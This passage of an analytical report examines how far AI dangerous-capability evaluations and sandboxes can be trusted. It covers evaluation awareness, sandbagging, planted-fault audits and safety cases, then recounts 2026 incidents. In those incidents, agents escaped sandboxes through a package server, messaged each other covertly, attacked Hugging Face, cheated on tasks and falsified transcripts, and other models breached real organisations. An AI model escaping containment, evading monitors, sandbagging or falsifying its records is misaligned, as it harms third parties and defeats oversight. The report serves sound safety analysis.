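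A model's ability to recognise tests is harder to correct for. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources came from evaluations and which came from real use. The score was how often a model rated a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better.

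Recognizing a test matters because it can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as quietly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test. The researchers altered that reasoning and concluded that the suspicion was at least part of the cause. A good result on such an evaluation therefore partly reflects the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

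In the worst case, a model hides an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system with very dangerous hacking skills that evaluators rate as a medium risk because it deliberately does badly. The paper cites an experiment in which a model strategically pretended to be less capable than it was. The experiment shows that sandbagging is possible, but not how often it occurs in models that nobody has prompted or trained to do it.

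### What a pass is worth

All of these problems reduce an evaluation's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models that it catches. The effect on a clean result is easy to calculate. Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. It has an evaluation that catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models:

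Dangerous models that pass: 100 × 0.2 = 20

Safe models that pass: 900 × 0.9 = 810

Chance that a model that passes is dangerous: 20 / (20 + 810) = 2.4%

A pass has reduced the risk to about a quarter of what it was. If the evaluation catches fewer dangerous models, the benefit quickly disappears:

| Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
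|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 810 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| 20% | 80 | 810 | 9.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

In the last row the evaluation flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so a pass provides no information at all.

Developers seldom know which row applies. A developer who considers sensitivities of 80% and 20% equally likely should use the average, 50%, and conclude that a model that passes still has a 5.8% chance of being dangerous. An evaluation of unknown sensitivity therefore supports only a weak claim of safety, however many questions it contains. More questions make the score more precise, but they don't help if the model does badly on all of them for the same wrong reason.

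A second evaluation has the same limitation. If two evaluations each catch 80% of dangerous models and fail independently, a model that passes both has about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. But if a dangerous model passes both because it recognises tests, which would be another common-cause failure, the second evaluation adds little and the chance stays near 2.4%.

A failed evaluation is more informative than a passed one. At 80% sensitivity, 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones would fail out of 1,000, so a model that fails has a 47% chance of being dangerous. Even at 20% sensitivity, the chance is about 18%, nearly double the 10% base rate. Failing a weak evaluation can therefore justify caution better than passing one can justify release.

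### Checking an evaluation

The natural way to measure an evaluation's sensitivity is to give it something it ought to catch, so that a miss is a failure of the evaluation. Aviation engineers do this when they qualify a checking tool by feeding it faulty logs. For an AI evaluation, researchers can train a model to have a known fault or hidden ability and see whether the evaluators find it. They can also use a known positive, such as an existing model that has shown the ability elsewhere.

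The verification competition applies this idea to its own tools. One set of problems, SoundnessBench, contains 60 properties, many with counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual methods of attack. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, the second-placed tool found 39 and the third-placed tool found only seven. Missing a counterexample does little harm if the tool then reports "unknown". But the competition penalises a tool for a wrong answer or for failing to back up a claimed counterexample, and it penalised eight answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed SoundnessBench.

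Without planted faults, a verifier's false proofs can go unnoticed, as the tests on small vision transformers illustrate. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. It may have done so, but the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the remaining problems may therefore fail to reveal errors in verifiers. A program that printed "proved" every time would also have scored 200, unless another tool had produced a valid counterexample.

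How a tool was built also matters less when its results can be checked against known answers. Claude Code, an AI coding system, built most of the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, over two months, and Vibecheck received no penalties in the main part of the competition. That counts in its favour even without evidence that the AI followed a good process. However, most of the problems have no independently known answer, so an error could have gone unnoticed.

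*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar experiment with a language model. The researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, did not. This is useful evidence about the effect of access, because outside evaluators often have no more access than the fourth team had. It is much weaker evidence about sensitivity, since all the teams examined the same model.

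The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether sandbagging can be detected. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models, some of them trained to do badly on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones. The second team could not do so reliably, partly because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Training worked better than detection, as the sandbagging models consistently showed their full ability after training on a single correct example of the task. But some honest models also improved, so improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

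Experiments of this size cannot establish a high sensitivity. By the formula for failure-free tests of shutdown systems, an evaluation would have to catch 14 out of 14 planted models to support a claim of 80% sensitivity at 95% confidence. Catching five out of five supports only about 55%. The planted models must also resemble the models that pose the real danger. A model that researchers have trained to sandbag may be easier to expose, or possibly harder, than one that learned to sandbag without being deliberately trained to. No one has a confirmed example of the second kind to compare.

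Outside reruns and replications catch other errors. In a rerun, another team repeats the same evaluation, which can reveal a wrong setting or a scoring mistake. For example, the verification competition's organisers routinely run every tool themselves, and they recalculate the output for each claimed counterexample because the tools' own figures are sometimes missing or wrong. In a replication, the second team designs its own test of the same claim. Only a replication is likely to help with flawed questions, because a rerun would use the same ones.

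### The claims behind a cyber evaluation

A safety case can make this dependence on the evaluation explicit. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model, even without safeguards, cannot increase the risk of cyberattacks. The template breaks the argument into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

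The upper claims are about the world. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker and examines at least the easiest ones. In the main example, the model would have to raise a technical person with no security training to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Experts must judge whether the list is adequate. For entirely new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for withdrawing the model.

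The developer then replaces the real danger with exercises that evaluators can score, in which the model must find and exploit weaknesses in a test system. From here on, every claim concerns the soundness of the evaluation:

| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The exercises are a good indicator of real ability | The developer chose exercises at which the model is weak |
| The pass mark matches what an apprentice can do | Volunteers in a study try less hard than real attackers |
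| Nothing else about the exercises matters | The template leaves this as an assumption |
| The test formats cover the danger | Evaluators test only conversations, and an attacker builds an autonomous agent |
| The model scored below the pass mark | Somebody ran or scored the test wrongly |
| The evaluators got the best out of the model | An attacker has better techniques or private training data |
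| The model did not underperform on purpose | Further training fails to bring out the hidden ability |
| Nothing else could have lowered the score | The template leaves this as an assumption |

The score supports only the fifth of the eight claims. Whether the score is meaningful depends on the other seven, so a developer who publishes only the score leaves out most of the argument.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later versions could give it a probability. If a developer were 95% sure of each of the eight claims, and they were independent, it could be only 0.95⁸, or 66%, sure that the whole argument holds. In about one case in three, the evaluation would not have shown what the developer claimed. This would not mean a 34% chance that the model is dangerous, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is faulty.

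The template's main protection against weak elicitation is a pass mark set low enough that an attacker somewhat better at elicitation would still not be dangerous. This should work for modest errors, but it would not have covered the difference between 29% and 95% on the hacking exercises unless the pass mark had been so low that many harmless models would have failed.

Goemans and colleagues considered deliberate underperformance very unlikely in the models of 2024, and they relied on further training to expose it. The British sandbagging experiment gives this approach some support, since training on one correct example was enough to expose the underperformance. But evaluators can supply a correct example only for a task that somebody already knows how to do, so the approach is least certain for abilities that exceed the evaluators' own. Balesni and colleagues, who studied the wider problem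 of models that hide their aims, acknowledged that many of the assumptions needed for safety arguments about such models had not yet been confidently satisfied.

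## What happened in 2026 when safeguards that AI developers relied on failed?

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators switch off the safeguards that normally stop it from trying. The sandbox then has to contain the model when it is most dangerous. In 2026 several sandboxes failed, and models entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI has published the most detail about what it relied on and what it checked before resuming, so its failures are the easiest to judge.

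One failure happened outside any hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company was trying out a model trained to work alone for long periods. It told the model to post its benchmark results only to an internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

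The sandbox's good record had therefore depended partly on models giving up. American nuclear operators can predict how a valve will perform from its past tests because it does the same job each time. But a sandbox's job gets harder as the model inside it improves, so its record is weak evidence that it will contain the next model.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations based on the failures and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. The model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the replay, and OpenAI published no catch rate, so the test shows an improvement but does not establish how reliable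 the monitor is.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym consists of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In July OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products and relied on a sandbox with no direct internet connection. Agents fetched any software they needed from a package server on OpenAI's network, and that server could reach the internet.

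In the earlier example, the package server offered a way out of the coding agent's sandbox. OpenAI's real sandbox had the same weak point. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but does not describe the tests. On 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in the package server to get online. They also used the server to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. The agents' isolation from the internet and their isolation from one another both depended on the package server, so this was a common-cause failure.

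Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

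The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym. No model had solved 198 of its tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. The agents soon found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked.

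AI agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, eight days after the first extraction, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its research systems, which the agents were by then also attacking. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

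The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. The account of what the agents involved in the incident did therefore has some independent support, but the explanation of why the safeguards failed and the claim that they are now better come from OpenAI alone.

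### Earlier warnings

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission during training. The leaders who handled the July response did not know how significant this was.
- **27 June.** A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.
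- **5 July.** The package server had crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the known route and rebuilt it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight, in the first minutes of 8 July.

In June, the on-call staff in effect presumed that the sandbox was fit for use until someone proved otherwise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a similar choice at Davis-Besse. In both cases, people had already seen signs of trouble.

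The July repair is harder to criticise, because OpenAI had found a specific flaw and corrected it. After the rebuild, three early attempts to reach outside sites through the package server failed. But by the formula for failure-free tests, three blocked attempts are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a barrier that fails 60% of the time. OpenAI had also kept the conditions that produced the first escape: persistent agents, very hard tasks and a shared server with a route to the internet. When a generator breaks at an American nuclear plant, the operator must check whether the same cause has affected the other one. The equivalent here would have been to look for other flaws in the package server before restarting it.

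### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations in which the agents escaped.

After the incident, OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring against the July activity and reports that it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. Agents reached the internet about three days before they extracted Hugging Face's secrets, so an early alert would have left time to act. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood. For its retrospective reviews, it also used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a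 new kind of failure.

An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. The evaluation continued after the June alert because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both claims could be correct if the monitors use a different record from the one the agents altered.

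In a separate pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

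### Evaluations that reached real systems by mistake

Other models escaped their test environments without finding a previously unknown flaw, because the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during such evaluations, the earliest of them in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

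In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system over the internet. Meta attributed this to a configuration error by an independent testing company, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). The case shows that a developer that outsources an evaluation still needs to verify the sandbox, because it is then relying on the testing company's sandbox as the safeguard.

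In these cases, the testers relied on a boundary between the exercise and real systems that did not exist. Such an error should be much easier to find than an unknown software flaw. Before each run, an engineer could try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the run if the attempt succeeded.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not tell them explicitly how they could use that access. OpenAI reports that the model took two unsanctioned actions, including using a credential that another laboratory's agent had left public. The institute considers the missing instructions a possible contributing cause. The connection worked as intended, so this was a failure of validation that a network test would not have caught.

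### The August pauses

OpenAI began disabling ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It also paused workloads in its research clusters if they allowed a frontier model to run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could safely resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model. Eleven days later, it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, staff attacked and strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects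 of development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically.

Under the new requirements in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), code written by a model has to run in a stronger sandbox, and the network is designed so that one compromised component cannot open a route to the internet by itself. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

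OpenAI kept many workloads involving Astra paused until it had moved them to the new environments. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards and the model's behaviour, then restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Each workload could thus restart only if it met certain conditions, as it would under a presumption of unfitness. But OpenAI mostly listed the controls a workload must have. It did not specify how often the monitors must catch an escape or how much testing a sandbox must survive. OpenAI also decided for itself when a workload had met the conditions.

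### The second pause and the restart

In September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access from an environment meant to be offline, and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, probably in error.

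After July, OpenAI removed many of the connections between its research systems and the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication services. It then had teams of AI agents attack its own environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Some weaknesses were configuration errors in services OpenAI ran, and others were previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

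One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so even users who had installed the latest release would have remained exposed for months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the developers released a new version after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

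Before restarting, OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It also decided to train frontier models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said its red team had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. This doesn't rule out routes that take more effort to exploit, or easy routes that the monitors would notice.

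No outside party has confirmed that the changes are sufficient. METR has argued that independent investigators should check whether a developer's planned countermeasures address an incident's root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### What prior verification would have caught

A rule that required developers to verify their safeguards before use would have helped with some of these weaknesses much more than others.

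| Weakness | Known beforehand? | Would the rule have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning monitors on the July evaluations | Yes, OpenAI had chosen what to monitor | Yes, because a monitor that is off can receive no credit |
| Possibly impossible tasks in ExploitGym | The creators of the test had raised the possibility | Yes, if the rule also covered evaluations |
| Agents reaching the internet in May | Yes, one team had seen it | Only if such a sighting suspended the approval |
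| Configuration errors at several organisations | Apparently not | Probably, if someone tested the connections before each run |
| Flaws in the package server | No | Perhaps, with a strong enough red team |

The package server is the difficult case because OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox, so merely requiring a test would have changed nothing. The server's flaws were unknown, but they could be found, since OpenAI's own agents found a way out within about a day of the restart on 7 July. The red team later found weaknesses in nearly every remaining service. A similar campaign in the spring might well have exposed the server's flaws.

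The campaign would have had to be very large, though. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. With invented figures, suppose that each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out:

Chance that at least one of 20,000 agents escapes: 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 86%

Chance that a red team finds the route in 1,000 attempts: 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10%

The red team would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it, which is more than the number of agents in the evaluation. In July, one agent's success was also enough for many others, because the agents shared what they found. Testers can find it in fewer attempts if they attack more skilfully than the agents would, for example by studying the source code. But the most skilled attacker available may be the model that the sandbox is supposed to contain, and testing with that model requires another sandbox that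 somebody already trusts.

A presumption of unfitness could have reduced the harm even without revealing the flaw. If OpenAI had not been allowed to rely on the sandbox alone, it would have needed another protection that did not depend on the package server, such as a working monitor that could stop the run, or machines with no route to the internet. Either might have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face, even though nobody knew how they would get out. But the added protection would have delayed the measurement of what the models could do or made it less realistic, and OpenAI uses those measurements to decide which safeguards its products need.

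## What do AI developers require of themselves before training or release?

OpenAI measures what its models can do partly because its policy requires specific safeguards for models with certain abilities. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared early versions from the three companies. In those versions, each company planned tests to bring out a model's full abilities and set conditions for halting development and deployment if its safeguards were insufficient. The companies have since rewritten these policies, and Anthropic has weakened its promise to halt.

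### The "cannot rule out" rule

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

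Evaluations often leave doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it had not established that the model could give dangerous help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied its "ASL-3" protections, which included classifiers that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

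OpenAI has followed the same rule. In December 2025, it was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, and in August 2026 it applied the rule to Astra at the Critical threshold.

The rule gives developers a reason to improve weak evaluations. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, who thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, considers danger ruled out only when that chance falls below 1%. If the model passes an evaluation that catches 99% of dangerous models, the chance falls to 0.1% and the developer can proceed. If the evaluation catches only 80%, the chance is still 2.4% after a pass, so the developer has to apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

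The 1% limit is invented. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" of the evidence, although it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model stays below the scores OpenAI chose in advance as warning signs, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that no further action is needed. The rule therefore offers less protection when everyone wrongly trusts an evaluation than when the panel recognises reasons to doubt it.

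### Astra at the Critical threshold

After OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Some of the model's training and evaluations already met them. OpenAI also extended compulsory monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

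By 1 September, OpenAI had run enough additional evaluations to settle Astra's classification. In *Path to Astra*, it designated the model its first Critical one in cybersecurity. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the start of a limited release two days later.

OpenAI's written rule was stricter than this sequence suggests. Under the 2025 framework, the company must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting its rules in mid-August. In the meantime, it relied on its new security and monitoring requirements. OpenAI followed its own policy only if those requirements amounted to the missing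 Critical standard, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether they did.

### Whether the safeguards must be shown to work

The "cannot rule out" rule is a presumption about the model, so a developer could assume the worst about the model's abilities and still assume, without much evidence, that the sandbox will contain it.

To meet the ASL-3 standard in its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to show by red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. It had already tested earlier versions of the filters on its products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a single method of getting the model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. None found one, but that version of the filters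 also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then put a more practical version online for a public challenge in February 2025, and four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The two results concern different versions of the filters, so the first result was weak evidence about the second version. The challenge also showed why Anthropic needed ways to detect and fix jailbreaks after release.

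OpenAI's framework also requires staff to show that a model's safeguards are sufficient once the model reaches High capability. Staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm and matches each with safeguards. They choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness, set a pass mark for it, and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. Otherwise it can ask for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

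On paper, then, developers should give no credit to an untested safeguard. But OpenAI expects most releases to need little new testing because they will reuse many existing safeguards. Relying on earlier tests is reasonable for a filter that handles the same kinds of request each time, but risky for a sandbox, which may have worked before only because weaker models stopped trying to escape.

After approval, the default reverses and safeguards are presumed to work until evidence suggests otherwise, much like equipment at an American reactor. OpenAI reviews its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected. But unlike a reactor's licence, the main text of its framework sets no fixed intervals for testing them.

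The framework also had weaker requirements for evaluations, where OpenAI turned out to need protection most. It required safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with High cyber ability before large-scale internal deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an evaluation, which arguably did not count as deployment. Security controls applied during development too, but OpenAI did not have to argue, as it did before such a deployment, that its sandbox and monitors could contain a misbehaving model.

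### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, addresses this gap. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings complexity that developers did not design.

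The fullest account of the technical safeguards is in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They fall into the following groups:

- **Alignment.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating. This involves cleaning the training tasks, partly by hand, and adjusting the graders, the systems that score a model's attempts, to penalise models that exploit flaws in a test. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since the model might otherwise learn to hide its intentions there. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which work may not proceed.
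- **Containment.** Red teams should repeatedly attack the sandbox, the infrastructure that hosts it and every service the model could reach.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch as much misbehaviour as possible, alert a person on call and be able to pause the run. Developers should keep the agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can later alter.

For the red-teaming, OpenAI suggests using "checkpoints", copies of the model saved partway through training, after a safety analysis. This partly addresses the problem that the most skilled attacker may be the model the sandbox is meant to contain. An early checkpoint is probably less dangerous to test with than the finished model, but it is also likely to miss some escape routes the finished model would find. This is presumably why OpenAI wants developers to repeat the exercise.

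#### Vetoes and automatic pauses

Several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology site, lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist as reviewers. The managers in charge of the run should also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that accountability should count in their performance reviews.

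Individual vetoes are stricter than a majority vote. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of rejecting a flawed case, only one flawed case in eight would get through:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

The reviewers would read the same document and work for the same company, so they could easily make the same mistake. The head of research may even be responsible for the run under review. British nuclear operators must add an examination by people with no ties to the supplier, and a veto within the company does not replace that.

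The guidelines also call for an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have stopped the September run in which a model reached an outside chatbot, because someone did respond to the alert. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, that staff were unsure whether it should have, and that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's August rule, which gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, fits this case better.

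#### Enforcing the rule in software

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job and obtains an identification number from Control Room. If the job uses models as agents, the researcher must link it to an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission.
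3. If a person or a monitor orders the job to stop, Control Room withdraws permission, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds.
4. If Control Room itself fails, no job gets any output.

OpenAI's Control Room builds a presumption of unfitness into software by stopping an agent when its monitor breaks. If the monitor only raised alarms, the agent would keep running after such a failure. OpenAI had applied Control Room to frontier research by mid-November and planned to extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

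Control Room can confirm that someone approved a safety case, but it cannot assess the quality of the case. The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or program decides to stop the job, and most of the September delay came before that decision. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or figures on how often it has stopped a job.

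OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, the opposite of the imbalance that Feakins and colleagues criticised.

### Reviews between stages

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company now requires a safety review of both a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment.

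OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research it does not yet trust the model's behaviour, so it depends mainly on sandboxes, monitors and the lack of a live internet connection. In internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet and the company's chat system and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's good behaviour, along with monitoring and limits on what it can do. In the terms used for the coding agent, the sandbox gets less credit at this stage, and evidence about the model's behaviour has to make up for it.

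The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" review these decisions, so OpenAI has not promised that they will examine every one.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, before its planned October release, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In its November account, OpenAI cites Astra as an example of a model it held back because more time was needed to meet its safety standards.

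Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that a model will not cause severe harm because it follows instructions, has sound values, would be caught by overseers, lacks the access it would need, or cannot act alone. A result showing that a model strays outside its authorised scope undermines the first argument, so OpenAI would have had to rely more heavily on the others. But it had just learned that some of its monitors and sandboxes were weaker than it thought.

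OpenAI gave up a product launch with this decision, so its internal tests evidently had some influence. But the decision is little evidence of which presumption the company uses, because the tests had found signs of a problem, and even a company that presumed its models safe should have held this one back. A better test would be how OpenAI handles a model with no bad results but little evidence that its safeguards work.

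#### Outside assessors

Until the autumn, OpenAI decided when outsiders would check its work. Under the 2025 framework, it would bring in third parties to test a model or its safeguards if it thought a release warranted this and suitable testers were available. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI systems. Apollo is to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in his newsletter on AI, the team will assess four claims:

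- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about it, the developers could detect this.

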